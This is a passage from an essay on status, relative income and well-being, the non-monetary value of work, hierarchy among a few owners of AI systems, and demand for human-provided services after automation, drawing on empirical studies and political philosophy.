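Frank's argument works only if people care more about rank for some goods than for others. If they cared equally about rank for every good, a family that cut back on holidays to buy a bigger house would lose as much rank in holidays as it gained in housing, so nobody would have a reason to start competing over houses. Frank reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot houses than a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation when others have six than two weeks when others have one. He infers that people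 work too much and spend too much on housing.

Frank also cites the median size of new American houses, which rose from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. Based on the median earner's income growth, one would have expected spending to rise by only about 15%. He thinks that rich people built larger houses, which changed what those just below them considered acceptable, and so on down the income scale. This is some evidence for his view, but people who buy new houses tend to be richer than the median earner, so imitation may not explain the whole gap.

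In 2006, Kashdan and Klein criticized as shaky Frank's assumption that leisure is much less positional than the goods he wants to tax. Whether that assumption holds matters for an economy transformed by AI. If machines made ordinary goods nearly free, people would have more money left to compete for houses, schools and other positional goods. Some of that money would only change hands, as when families bid up rents near a good school and landlords gain what tenants lose. But hours of useless tutoring would be a loss to everyone, unless the tutor was a machine that cost almost nothing to run.

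### Do people mind low rank for its own sake?

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the smaller income. When the question was about vacation time, fewer than a fifth chose the world where they had less of it but more than others had.

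When Solnick and Hemenway asked about income again in a 2005 study, only 33% chose a higher rank with $50,000 over a lower rank with $100,000. When every income was four times as large, 48% chose the higher rank. Keynes's division between absolute and relative needs would predict this increase, since people who have met their absolute needs give up less by choosing rank.

A larger German survey found weaker preferences for rank. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people whether they would rather have €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. Thirty-three percent chose the smaller income, the highest share for any of the six items. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead of others than to have more in absolute terms, which may help explain the appeal of embryo selection. For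 leisure, 25% chose to be ahead, not very far below the share for income, which lends Kashdan and Klein some support.

People answering these surveys give up nothing, so they may not know or say what they would really do. *Choosing Your Pond*, by Bottan and Perez-Truglia, followed 1,080 senior medical students in the United States who were making a real decision about where to train. The same salary ranks a doctor higher in a poor city than in a rich one. The study found evidence that the students cared about relative income, by combining their choices with their beliefs about each place and giving some of them new information.

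The economist Bryan Caplan (2025) argues in *People Barely Care About Relative Income* that rank matters very little. Migration gives this view some support, because millions of people who ranked fairly high in poor countries have moved to rich ones where they started near the bottom. However, some migrants may still compare themselves with the people they left behind.

In 2005 Erzo Luttmer compared the happiness of roughly 10,000 Americans with average earnings in their local areas. Among people with similar incomes, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income.

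People choose where to live, so those who stretch their budgets to live among the rich may differ from others in ways that make them unhappy. Luttmer followed the same people over several years to reduce this problem, and Frank thinks this selection doesn't explain the result. Prices also complicate the comparison, since the same salary buys less in a rich area. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used Gallup surveys and found that people are happier when their nearest neighbours are richer but less happy when the wider region is, possibly because rich neighbours bring good parks and schools while a rich region brings high prices. Peter Kuhn and colleagues studied people whose neighbours had become richer by chance, through a lottery, and found no loss of happiness.

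In 2008 a newspaper put the salaries of all California state employees online. In an experiment reported in *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the website listing their colleagues' pay. They surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share who had looked at the site from about 20% to nearly 50%.

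Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who were "very likely" to look for another job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The true effect of seeing the salaries is probably larger, because half the people who got the email never looked at them. The email made people paid above the median no happier. Rank also mattered more than the size of the gap in pay.

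This is good evidence of cause and effect, though only about one in five employees answered the survey. Why they were upset is less clear. The satisfaction measure included a question about whether their pay was fair, so some may have been upset because they felt cheated by their employer, not because they minded having low rank.

*The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) examines what happened after Norwegians' tax records became easy to search online in 2001, which let people look up what anyone earned. The happiness gap between richer and poorer people grew by 29%. Perez-Truglia thinks the gap grew partly because people saw their own rank differently, though this probably doesn't explain all of it. People may also have begun to treat each other differently once they knew what others earned.

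The dislike of being behind may not even depend on money. In *The relative income effect* (2025), people online learned how many points they and another person had received, and whether the points were worth anything. They were happier with points they could exchange for money. But they disliked having fewer than the other person even when the points were worthless, so comfortable people might still mind losing contests with nothing at stake. (In the economist Alex Imas's experiments, people also valued things more when others couldn't have them.)

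### Does low rank make people ill?

The best-known evidence comes from the Whitehall studies of British civil servants, which the epidemiologist Michael Marmot made famous. The first began in 1967 with about 18,000 men. Over ten years, men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of men in the highest. Even professionals with secure jobs and decent salaries had higher death rates than the administrators just above them, so poverty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Differences in smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol explained only part of the gap.

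A second study, which began in 1985 with 10,308 men and women, linked heart disease to having little control over one's work. Marmot concluded that low standing and lack of control are themselves bad for health.

The main problem is reverse causation, since poor health can also keep people in low grades. The economists Anne Case and Christina Paxson reanalysed the second study in 2011 and found that health and family circumstances in childhood predicted which grade people entered and how far they rose. People in better health were more likely to be promoted later, but a higher grade did not predict better self-rated health later. Separately, Silvia Stringhini and colleagues found that smoking, drinking, diet and exercise, measured repeatedly, accounted for 72% of the difference in death rates between high and low grades in the second study. This doesn't rule out Marmot's explanation, since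 low rank could be one reason people smoke, but it makes a direct effect of rank look smaller.

Researchers have used monkeys to approximate an experiment nobody can run on people, in which each person is randomly assigned a rank for life. In a 2016 study in *Science*, Noah Snyder-Mackler and colleagues put 45 female rhesus macaques into groups of five, adding them one at a time. Newcomers usually end up below the females already there, so the order of arrival largely determined rank. About a year later the researchers rearranged the groups, and many of the females changed rank.

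Immune cells from low-ranking female monkeys showed more activity in genes that promote inflammation. When a female's rank changed, her gene activity changed with it, which reverse causation can't explain. All the monkeys had plenty of food.

But a low-ranking macaque gets attacked more and groomed less, and a captive one can't leave. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of rank from those of bullying and loneliness. It also measured gene activity, not disease or length of life. High rank also has drawbacks in some species. Laurence Gesquiere and colleagues found that the top male in wild baboon groups had higher levels of stress hormones than the male just below him. The macaque findings are a reason to worry about a society where people of low rank have to put up with mistreatment, but they are much weaker evidence about one where the accountant's neighbours are kind to her.

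### Whose rank do people compare with their own?

If people mostly compare themselves with friends and colleagues, a few distant trillionaires may not bother them much. In 2012 the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported that the respect people receive in groups they belong to predicts their happiness better than their income or education does. In one of the four studies, business students whose standing among the people around them rose after graduation became happier.

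In another of the four, an experiment, people who imagined having high standing reported greater well-being, but the result failed to replicate. FORRT's *The Local-Ladder Effect*, part of a database of replications, lists the original difference as 0.57 standard deviations, while a much larger study in 2018 found a difference of 0.04 in the opposite direction. The remaining evidence is mostly correlational, and the correlation may arise because cheerful people find it easier to win respect.

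An experiment in Finland gives stronger evidence that local rank matters. In *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues invited 20,000 people aged 35 to 45, and about 6,600 took part. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell each participant how their income ranked among people of the same age, education, occupation or municipality, how it ranked in the whole country, or nothing. Learning their rank in one of the narrower groups clearly affected people's satisfaction with their income, but learning their national rank had little effect. The effects on overall life satisfaction were weaker and less certain.

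Finns who underestimated their rank outnumbered those who overestimated it by almost nine to one, so learning their actual rank cheered up more people than it upset. This could happen only because people had been wrong about their rank, and the same information would cheer up nobody in a society where everyone already knew theirs.

National rank looks more important in Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown's *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being in 109 nations* (2026), which compared income rank with income itself using Gallup surveys of more than 90,000 people. Only rank predicted how highly people rated their lives. People at the top of their country's ranking rated their lives about one point higher on a ten-point scale than people at the bottom, twice the difference associated with a college degree. These are correlations, and happier people may earn more.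 The link with rank also disappeared when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size, so it may be less reliable than the size of the survey suggests.

In most countries, people's happiness depended on how many others earned more than they did, not on how much more those others earned. If that held in the future, the wealth of a tiny group of owners would barely affect other people's happiness. If 1,000 people rose above ten million others, each of the ten million would fall by only 0.01% of the ranking, which would lower their rating by about a ten-thousandth of a point. No study has tested gaps as wide as the ones Trammell and Patel predict, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests the accountant would suffer more from ranking below her friends than from being ruled by billionaires she never meets.

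The researchers also found that the link between income rank and well-being was about 80% weaker in countries with the most civic engagement. Gallup usually measures civic engagement by asking whether people give to charity, volunteer or help strangers, so the finding isn't evidence about voting. But it fits the idea that low income hurts less where people have other ways to earn respect.

### Is a steep hierarchy wrong if nobody is poor?

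Something can be unjust without making people unhappy, so the psychological evidence doesn't settle whether people with low rank would have grounds for complaint. Suppose that 1,000 people own all of a country's AI systems and appoint its government. The other ten million, including the accountant, each receive the equivalent of $200,000 a year and excellent medical care. The rulers have never cut the payments, but nobody could stop them if they tried.

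The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether people have enough, not whether some have more than others. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If they share equally, each gets four and they all die, but giving five units each to eight of them saves those eight. By "enough" Frankfurt meant much more than survival. He thought people have enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content without more. He also thought that people who keep comparing themselves with others lose sight of what they themselves care about.

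On this view, the rulers' fortunes aren't wrong in themselves. The accountant's insecurity might be wrong, because it may not be reasonable to be content with an income that someone else can stop at any time. Frankfurt also accepted that great wealth can do harm, for instance by giving the rich too much political influence. But if the payments were secure and the rulers used their power well, he would have little reason to object to the ranking.

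Paula Casal and other critics reply that this ignores benefits to people who already have enough. If the rulers could cheaply share a drug that added twenty healthy years and refused, their refusal would seem unfair even if everyone else already lived to ninety. Frankfurt's defenders could say that people without the drug no longer have enough. But then what counts as enough depends partly on what others have, which is close to what Frankfurt wanted to deny.

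A less sympathetic response is that complaints about the rich are envy. If the accountant would be glad to see the rulers' yachts sink even though she gained nothing, she is probably envious, and her envy doesn't oblige the rulers to sink them. Frank agrees that society should discourage envy, but says that ending envy wouldn't end the arms races, because a family that spends less than its neighbours on housing may still have to send its children to a worse school. John Rawls thought envy could be excusable when a gap was so large that it damaged people's self-respect.

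Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, largely accepts the envy objection. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she criticised egalitarians who want to compensate people for bad luck in their possessions or talents. She couldn't see how wanting what someone else has puts that person under an obligation. She thinks the aim of equality is a society whose members relate to one another as equals, and that differences in income matter mostly when they interfere with that.

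Anderson's later work separates hierarchies of command, standing and esteem. People at the bottom of a hierarchy of command take orders from others who don't answer to them. Decisions give less weight to the interests of people with low standing, and others look down on people with low esteem. The accountant is certainly at the bottom of the hierarchy of command, since the rulers answer to nobody. She may also be at the bottom in standing, and perhaps in esteem, though her neighbours might respect her more than they respect the rulers.

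This complaint still applies when the rulers are generous. The philosopher Philip Pettit compares such cases to that of a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still lives by his permission and has good reason to keep him happy. The accountant might likewise hesitate to criticise the government, even if it had never punished anyone. She can object to this dependence without wanting power herself.

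In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to be set beneath another person, separate from any claim to be better off. This might seem to condemn the power that judges, managers and police officers have over others, but Kolodny answers that several things can make such power acceptable. It may cover only a narrow part of life, or the people under it may be able to leave. It may belong to an office with fixed rules, and the people under it may have an equal say in who holds the office. A traffic officer can stop a driver but can't decide how she lives, and both can vote for the government that makes the traffic laws.

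Little of this applies to the 1,000 rulers. Their power comes from what they own and extends to everyone's income. Nobody else can vote them out, and the accountant could escape their power only if another country took her in. Kolodny's complaint is about being below other people, so it applies to the people who control AI systems but not to the systems themselves, even if they surpass everyone.

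The hardest problem for Anderson and Kolodny is that the ten million might not care. If they rarely think about the rulers and are as happy as citizens of a democracy, it is fair to ask who is worse off. One reply is that people can have a complaint about something that doesn't hurt them, as a wife does if her husband has an affair she never discovers. That seems right, but it doesn't show how serious the wrong is. Someone with a sick child might reasonably prefer an unaccountable government that cured the child to a democracy that couldn't. Anderson and Kolodny can accept this, since neither has to say that equality outweighs everything else.

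Changing one feature of the case at a time shows how these views differ. If everyone gained an equal vote that the rulers couldn't ignore, and the 1,000 kept their fortunes but couldn't use them to buy influence, most of Anderson's and Kolodny's objection would disappear. The payments would also be more secure, which would help with Frankfurt's worry, but the richest would still get the seafront flats. If instead the 1,000 gave away their fortunes but went on choosing the government, there would be no riches to envy, and the flats might go to anyone, but the accountant would still depend on the goodwill of people she couldn't remove.

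## What does work give people besides pay?

When the accountant lost her job, she lost her salary, her colleagues and her standing among them. A monthly payment would replace the salary, but not necessarily the colleagues or the standing.

### What people say they work for

In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs of Oxford and Google DeepMind surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. He asked workers how much they valued eight features of a job, and sorted 6,224 of them into four profiles by what they rated highest. He then asked what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit, with offers rising from 60% to 120% of their current pay in steps of ten points. He also asked how they would spend their time if they lost their job but received a basic income.

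| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Median income needed to quit, as a share of pay | Would refuse even 120% | Would look for paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society (intrinsic) | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits (transactional) | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% |
| Belonging and company (community) | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% |
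| Status or recognition (status-driven) | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% |

The profiles hardly vary with income. Intrinsic workers make up 32% of those in low-income households and 34% of those in high-income ones, and status-driven workers make up 19% of both. So it isn't only people with interesting, well-paid careers who would lose something besides money. Countries differ more. In the US 38% of workers are transactional, compared with 19% in Denmark, where a generous welfare state may make pay less of a worry. (The Indian respondents answered online and were mostly graduates, so they say little about India as a whole.)

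The 26% figure probably understates how many people care about pay at least as much as anything else. Nearly a third of the classified workers had two or three kinds of reward tied for their highest rating. Jacobs classified them by whichever of the tied rewards fewer people rate that highly, which is never pay when the tie is at the maximum rating. A nurse who called her salary, her benefits and everything about her sense of purpose "very important" would therefore count as intrinsic.

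A slight majority of people would quit their jobs if guaranteed an income of 80% of their pay, and about three-quarters would quit for 100%. But a fifth would stay even if offered 120%, and this share is nearly the same for low and high earners.

How can most people value more than money in their work and still give it up for less than they earn? Jacobs models the income a person needs in order to quit as:

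T = M + (W − V)/α

The yearly payment someone would accept to quit her job equals her current pay plus the non-monetary value of working, minus the non-monetary value of life without that job. Both values are converted to dollars using how much an extra dollar is worth to her. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year, values her colleagues and sense of purpose at $10,000, and values her free time and what she could do with it at $22,000. She would quit for $48,000 a year, or 80% of her pay, because she values what she would gain by leaving at $12,000 more than the colleagues and purpose she would lose.

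Status-driven workers would leave their jobs for the smallest guaranteed income, even though a payment can't replace prestige. Jacobs suggests that they see the income as a safety net while they look for something more prestigious. More than half would look for paid work or start a business, and as a group they were the most confident of finding another job as good as their own. By contrast, 79% of transactional workers would rest, pursue hobbies or travel, and 57% of intrinsic workers would volunteer or care for others.

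Among people who accepted one of the offers, status-driven workers asked for about two percentage points less than transactional ones, after adjusting for age, income and other differences. But the gap is no longer statistically significant when people who refused every offer are included. In the adjusted figures, intrinsic and community-oriented workers were also almost as likely as status-driven ones to plan on more paid work, so those plans can't fully explain the result. It is safer to conclude that status-driven workers don't ask for extra money to leave.

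Their plan also depends on having better jobs to move to. A lawyer who would gladly quit for 60% of her pay to start a company may be counting on a rise in status that full automation would make impossible. The low value she puts on her present job is therefore weak evidence of what she would lose if all such jobs disappeared.

Nobody in the survey had to quit, and people may misjudge what they would do. Some of those who refused 120% may also have doubted that anyone would keep paying them. Claudia Strauss's *What Work Means* (2024) describes a rough real-world comparison. From April to July 2020, the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which gave about three-quarters of unemployed people more than their old pay. Half of those who received the supplement went back to work before it ended.

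That suggests people are keener to work than Jacobs's respondents claimed. But everyone knew the 2020 supplement was temporary, and someone who turned down her old employer might have had no job when the payments stopped. Jacobs, by contrast, asked about an income that would last.

### What happens when people lose work or receive money

The classic study of unemployment comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there in the early 1930s, when about three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. The villagers had plenty of time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. Men drifted through the day and struggled to say what they had done. The women still had housework, which kept some order in their days.

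The villagers were also very poor, so the study couldn't separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing money. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one village woman who insisted that she missed more than her wages: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a structure for their time, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, a recognised place in society and a reason to be active.

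Later researchers tried to separate the two losses by following the same people over time. In 1998 Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann reported that German men became much less satisfied with their lives when they lost their jobs, and that the fall in income explained only a small part of this. In another German study, Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked people how they had felt hour by hour the day before. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives but had enjoyed the day about as much as employed people, because they had spent more of it on things they liked. Unemployment seems to affect how people judge their lives more than how much they enjoy their days, which fits a loss of standing better than boredom, though people can still feel that a pleasant day was pointless when they look back on it.

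Hussam and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment, in Bangladesh's camps for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. They randomly divided 745 adults into three groups. One group got a part-time job, walking around their part of the camp several times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing. Another got the same money without the work, and the third got only a small fee for answering surveys. After two months, the job improved an index of mental well-being by 0.21 units, while the cash improved it by 0.06, which could have been chance. The researchers then offered the workers another week of work without pay, and 69% were willing to do it.

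The job made people feel more valuable to their families, although families in the cash group received just as much money. The researchers found little sign that having company or doing a task useful to the community mattered. If the same is true of the accountant, her monthly payment could support her children as well as her salary did without making her feel that she was supporting them. But the refugees had fled mass violence, and the law barred them from most work, so the effect might be much smaller for someone with a comfortable home and a choice of things to do.

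In 2020 Austria's public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that includes Marienthal. Job guarantees like this one can test what work does for people. To evaluate the program, Kasy and Lehner (2025, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*) matched 62 people into pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. Nobody turned down the offer of a job.

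Two months after the first group started work, its members reported more activity and greater well-being than the people still waiting. Their score for social recognition was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for those waiting. Most of the gains lasted into the following year. Only about twenty people in each group answered most of the survey questions, and the first group also had €392 a month more to live on, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the work.

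People in the first group didn't rate their social status higher than those still waiting did. But both groups rated it higher than unemployed people in similar towns did, at about 0.60 compared with 0.50. Kasy and Lehner think the waiting group's status may have risen because its members, then in training, expected to start work soon. If so, status depends partly on having a recognised place to go, not only on the daily tasks. The comparison between towns is weaker than the experiment, though, since only about a third of the people in the other towns answered.

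Trials of basic income test the opposite change, in which people receive money but can keep their jobs. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they looked for work or found it. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 among other unemployed people, although most people in both groups didn't answer the survey. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced. Recipients may have been happier because they no longer had to meet officials' requirements, which would be a gain in agency more than in income.

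A larger American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The people who got $1,000 worked between one and two hours less a week on average. They reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these gains soon faded. The trial suggests that extra money neither makes most people stop working nor improves their mental health for long. It can't show how people would feel without jobs, because most recipients kept theirs.

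### Would it hurt less if nobody had a job?

An unemployed person today lives mostly among people who work. They may ask what she does, and she may feel that she is failing to do her share. After full automation she would be in the same position as everyone else, so some of the harm of unemployment that researchers measure now might disappear.

Several studies suggest that being out of work hurts less when people aren't expected to have a job. In 2003 Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy when more people around them were unemployed too. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that the life satisfaction of long-term unemployed Germans rose sharply when they began to call themselves retired, although their days and incomes had changed little. Among people who retired straight from a job, life satisfaction hardly changed. Pensioners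 aren't supposed to be working, so having no job doesn't count against them.

Unemployed people also have trouble finding company during the week. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim used surveys of more than 500,000 Americans and found that unemployed people's moods improved at weekends almost as much as workers' did. Free time on a weekday is worth less when most other people are at work. If nobody had to work, people could see their friends on any day.

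Marienthal is evidence on the other side. Almost everyone in the village lost their work at the same time, so few neighbours could look down on them, and they had one another's company all week. Yet their lives became emptier. Poverty may explain much of this, and the villagers still held the values they had as factory workers a few years earlier.

The refugee camp experiment seems to support the same conclusion as Marienthal, since a job still helped even though only 11% of participants had worked in the previous month. But where hardly anyone works, a job can also raise a person's status relative to their neighbours. If that was part of the benefit, giving everyone the same job would have helped each person less. Hussam and colleagues didn't vary how many neighbours had jobs, so their experiment can't settle this.

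The studies suggest that a good part of the harm of unemployment comes from not working when others expect you to, and that this part would shrink if nobody worked. The transition could therefore be harder than what follows it. If AI replaced accountants ten years before electricians, the accountants would spend those years unemployed while most people still had jobs. Even afterwards, people who had built their identity around a job might adjust less easily than children who had never expected to have one.

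### Respect matters more than a vocation

People can miss a job without having loved it. The anthropologist Strauss interviewed Americans from a wide range of backgrounds and concluded that only a minority live for their work. Most have what she calls a "diligent 9-to-5 work ethic": they take pride in doing the job well and are happy to go home afterwards. Many described past jobs as fun because they liked the tasks or the people. They also wanted to feel productive and to have others recognise their contributions.

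Strauss found similar feelings in reporters' interviews with workers laid off during the pandemic. A woman who worked at a visitor center in Michigan hated having no job to go to, "not so much for the money, but just for a part of my sanity". Reporters tend to choose striking quotations, so these can't show how common the feeling was.

Life stories from the 1930s suggest that finding meaning in work isn't new. The US government hired out-of-work writers to record the lives of ordinary people, most of them over fifty. *American Life Histories* (Lagakos, Michalopoulos and Voth, 2025) used human readers and AI language models to analyse more than 1,300 of these accounts. It found that work and contributions to the community were sources of meaning, along with the family and close relationships that earlier research had stressed. Clara Collier writes in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* that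 the speakers valued doing their work well, the skills they had learned, and recognition from bosses and fellow workers, and didn't especially care whether the work was a true vocation.

The writers recorded these stories during the Depression, and the columnist Tim Harford (2026) wonders in *The paradox of work* whether widespread unemployment influenced them. People may value jobs more when jobs are scarce. The writers had also been unemployed until a government program hired them, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. But people wanted competence and control at work before the Depression. Schneider, in *Meaningful Work in Historical Perspective*, points to nineteenth-century workers who took industrial action to protect skilled crafts, and to early twentieth-century strikes against employers' growing control over how people did their jobs.

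If people mainly want respect and a chance to be good at something, they don't need paid work, since a choir or a football club can offer both. But strangers will respect someone for her job without knowing her family or belonging to her circle. Collier worries that in societies without work, people lose this and come to depend on their group for respect. A job also shows that somebody needs the result, because they pay for it. The accountant could keep the books for her choir, but if an AI system could do it instantly for nothing, she might suspect that the choir was letting her do it out of kindness.

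### Lost status and populist votes

Political scientists have studied how people respond when they lose status but not necessarily income. Many workers threatened by automation have turned to right-wing populist parties, including some that don't favor larger welfare payments. If voters cared only about money, these workers would mostly support parties that promised more redistribution.

In 2017 Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that people in developed democracies who placed themselves low on a ladder of social status were more likely to support the populist right. They argued that many men without college degrees had lost standing as their jobs lost prestige and cultural attitudes changed. Thomas Kurer, who followed individual workers in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, argued that people turned to right-wing populist parties less because they had become poor than because they felt they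 were falling behind others. Support came especially from workers who still had their routine jobs and wages but saw their place in society shrinking as such jobs disappeared.

This may explain why welfare payments seem to do little to prevent the backlash. Jacobs cites research by Jane Gingrich, who found that generous state support did not clearly reduce populist voting among workers exposed to automation. A payment can replace a machinist's wages without restoring the respect he got for a skill few others had. However, low status and low income usually go together, and people who already resent the political system may rate their own status lower, so these studies can't fully isolate the effect of status.

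Jacobs's own survey gives the theory little support on voting. Workers in all four profiles were about equally likely to intend to vote for right-wing or populist parties, and believing that AI would replace their own job made no clear difference in any profile. Intrinsic and status-driven workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were, if anything, less likely to support such parties.

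Jacobs found that workers who thought AI would harm jobs in their industry also tended to think it would harm their country's political system. This link was somewhat stronger among people who valued more than pay. For each standard deviation increase in expected harm to jobs, expected harm to the political system rose by around 0.5 standard deviations in this group, compared with 0.41 among transactional workers. Part of the link may exist only because pessimistic people answer every question about AI pessimistically. In the UK, Jacobs also asked whether the rich and powerful had rigged the system. Workers who expected AI to harm their industry believed this more strongly, and the link was about as strong among transactional workers as among the others.

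These results are compatible with the idea that lost status drives populism, because Jacobs measured what people value in a job, not whether they have lost status. A status-driven manager with an excellent job has no loss of status to be angry about yet. Most of the workers he surveyed also still had the jobs they feared losing, and 81% were satisfied with them.

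## Would demand for human-made goods and services keep people needed?

Some patients would still want a human nurse even if a machine could do every part of the job. If enough customers prefer humans in enough jobs, people could keep earning money after full automation, and an accountant replaced by AI might find work again.

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that people's desire for things others can't have might help keep people employed by sustaining demand for human-made goods and services. Imas teaches at the University of Chicago and directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. Many people fear instead that competition for status will replace useful work.

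### From cheap goods to human company

Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. He includes the work of nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and waiters. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. The stores always had baristas, though, so customers may have disliked hurried service rather than the machines. In an interview for *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Imas called artists and performers "red herrings". He thinks customers simply like dealing with other people, including baristas.

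If AI makes clothes, furniture and software much cheaper, people whose incomes hold steady can buy more, but few will want many more of these goods. They will spend much of the savings on things they used to limit, like restaurant meals, a personal trainer or smaller classes for their children. If they want humans to provide these services, that money pays wages. Something similar happened after machines transformed American farming. About 40% of workers farmed in 1900, and under 2% do now. People spend a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved to factories and then to services.

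Economists call demand homothetic if people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are, and non-homothetic if the proportions change. They measure the change with the income elasticity of demand. If a good has an elasticity of 1.2, a household with 10% more to spend will spend about 12% more on it.

*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates that the average American household has an expenditure elasticity of 1.20 for services and 0.83 for manufactured goods. With these elasticities, if a household spends $54,000 a year on manufactured goods, $46,000 on services and nothing else, a 10% larger budget at the same prices would raise its spending to about $58,500 on goods and $51,500 on services. The share going to services would rise only from 46% to 47%. If the budget instead grew a hundredfold and the gap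 between the two elasticities stayed the same, services would take 82%.

Prices add to the shift. A therapist can't see a hundred times as many clients, so as machine-made goods get cheaper, an hour with her becomes more expensive by comparison. If clients don't cut back much, therapy takes a larger share of their spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually discuss it as a problem for schools and hospitals, but Imas welcomes it because it would keep people in work.

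Comin and his coauthors also studied how workers moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries after the Second World War. In the 2019 draft that Imas quotes, they attributed over 75% of the movement their model predicts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. In 2020, they put the figure for incomes at over 73%. Timo Boppart, who used American data and different assumptions about demand, had found that incomes and prices mattered about equally.

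This is good evidence that richer people buy different things, but not that they want humans to provide them. The "services" in the household data include housing, utilities and television subscriptions, so a family that moves to a bigger flat shifts its spending towards services without showing any preference for human providers.

Imas notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He adds that relational work such as teaching, care and hospitality already employs nearly 50 million Americans. That is almost a third of workers, though machines could take over many of their tasks. Imas would still call a doctor's job relational if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, provided that patients would pay more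 for a human to do that. But a hospital might need far fewer doctors if that were all they did.

### Paying for what others can't have

Imas thinks demand for human work could keep growing because part of that demand comes from people comparing themselves with others. He borrows the idea of mimetic desire from the French thinker René Girard, who held that people want things because others want them. Imas adds that people want things even more when others can't have them.

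Imas and Madarász (2023) tested this with auctions in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* describes one in which 274 people could bid up to the $15 they had just earned in another study for a T-shirt made for the experiment. In one group, the researchers barred some people at random from bidding. In another, people could bid only if they signalled that they wanted the shirt, and in a third, anyone could bid. Average bids were highest in the group with random exclusion. Imas reports that willingness to pay roughly doubled in their experiments when people learned that others would miss out, although Chicago Booth elsewhere gives the premium as 50% or more. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone.

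Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints, and varied what they told them about AI's part in making the picture. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas thinks people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. (In an interview two months later, he said that the number of copies made no difference to what people paid for the AI print, which doesn't match the 21%.)

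The T-shirt experiment doesn't involve human labor. A company could satisfy the same desire by having a machine make only one of an item. The art experiment links exclusivity to human work, but most of the jobs Imas has in mind aren't exclusive. A barista serves whoever walks in, and a nurse's value to a patient rarely depends on other patients not having one. For those jobs, his argument depends on people liking human company, which neither experiment tested.

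We also can't infer from higher bids how many people could earn a living this way. Suppose a customer values a machine-made mug at $10 and a handmade one at $15. She will pay at most $5 more for the handmade mug, so if machine-made mugs cost almost nothing, a potter who needs an hour to make a mug can earn little more than $5 an hour. To support many potters, that $5 premium would have to grow quickly as customers got richer, and Imas doesn't report how the premiums in his experiments varied with income.

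### Do buyers pay more for human work?

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans than for AI-made equivalents. Many experiments reviewed in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) also found that people liked the same painting or piece of music less when told a machine had made it. But the preference seems to depend on how people compare the two. Columbia Business School describes research in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less in one exercise, but gave human art no premium unless they saw it beside AI art.

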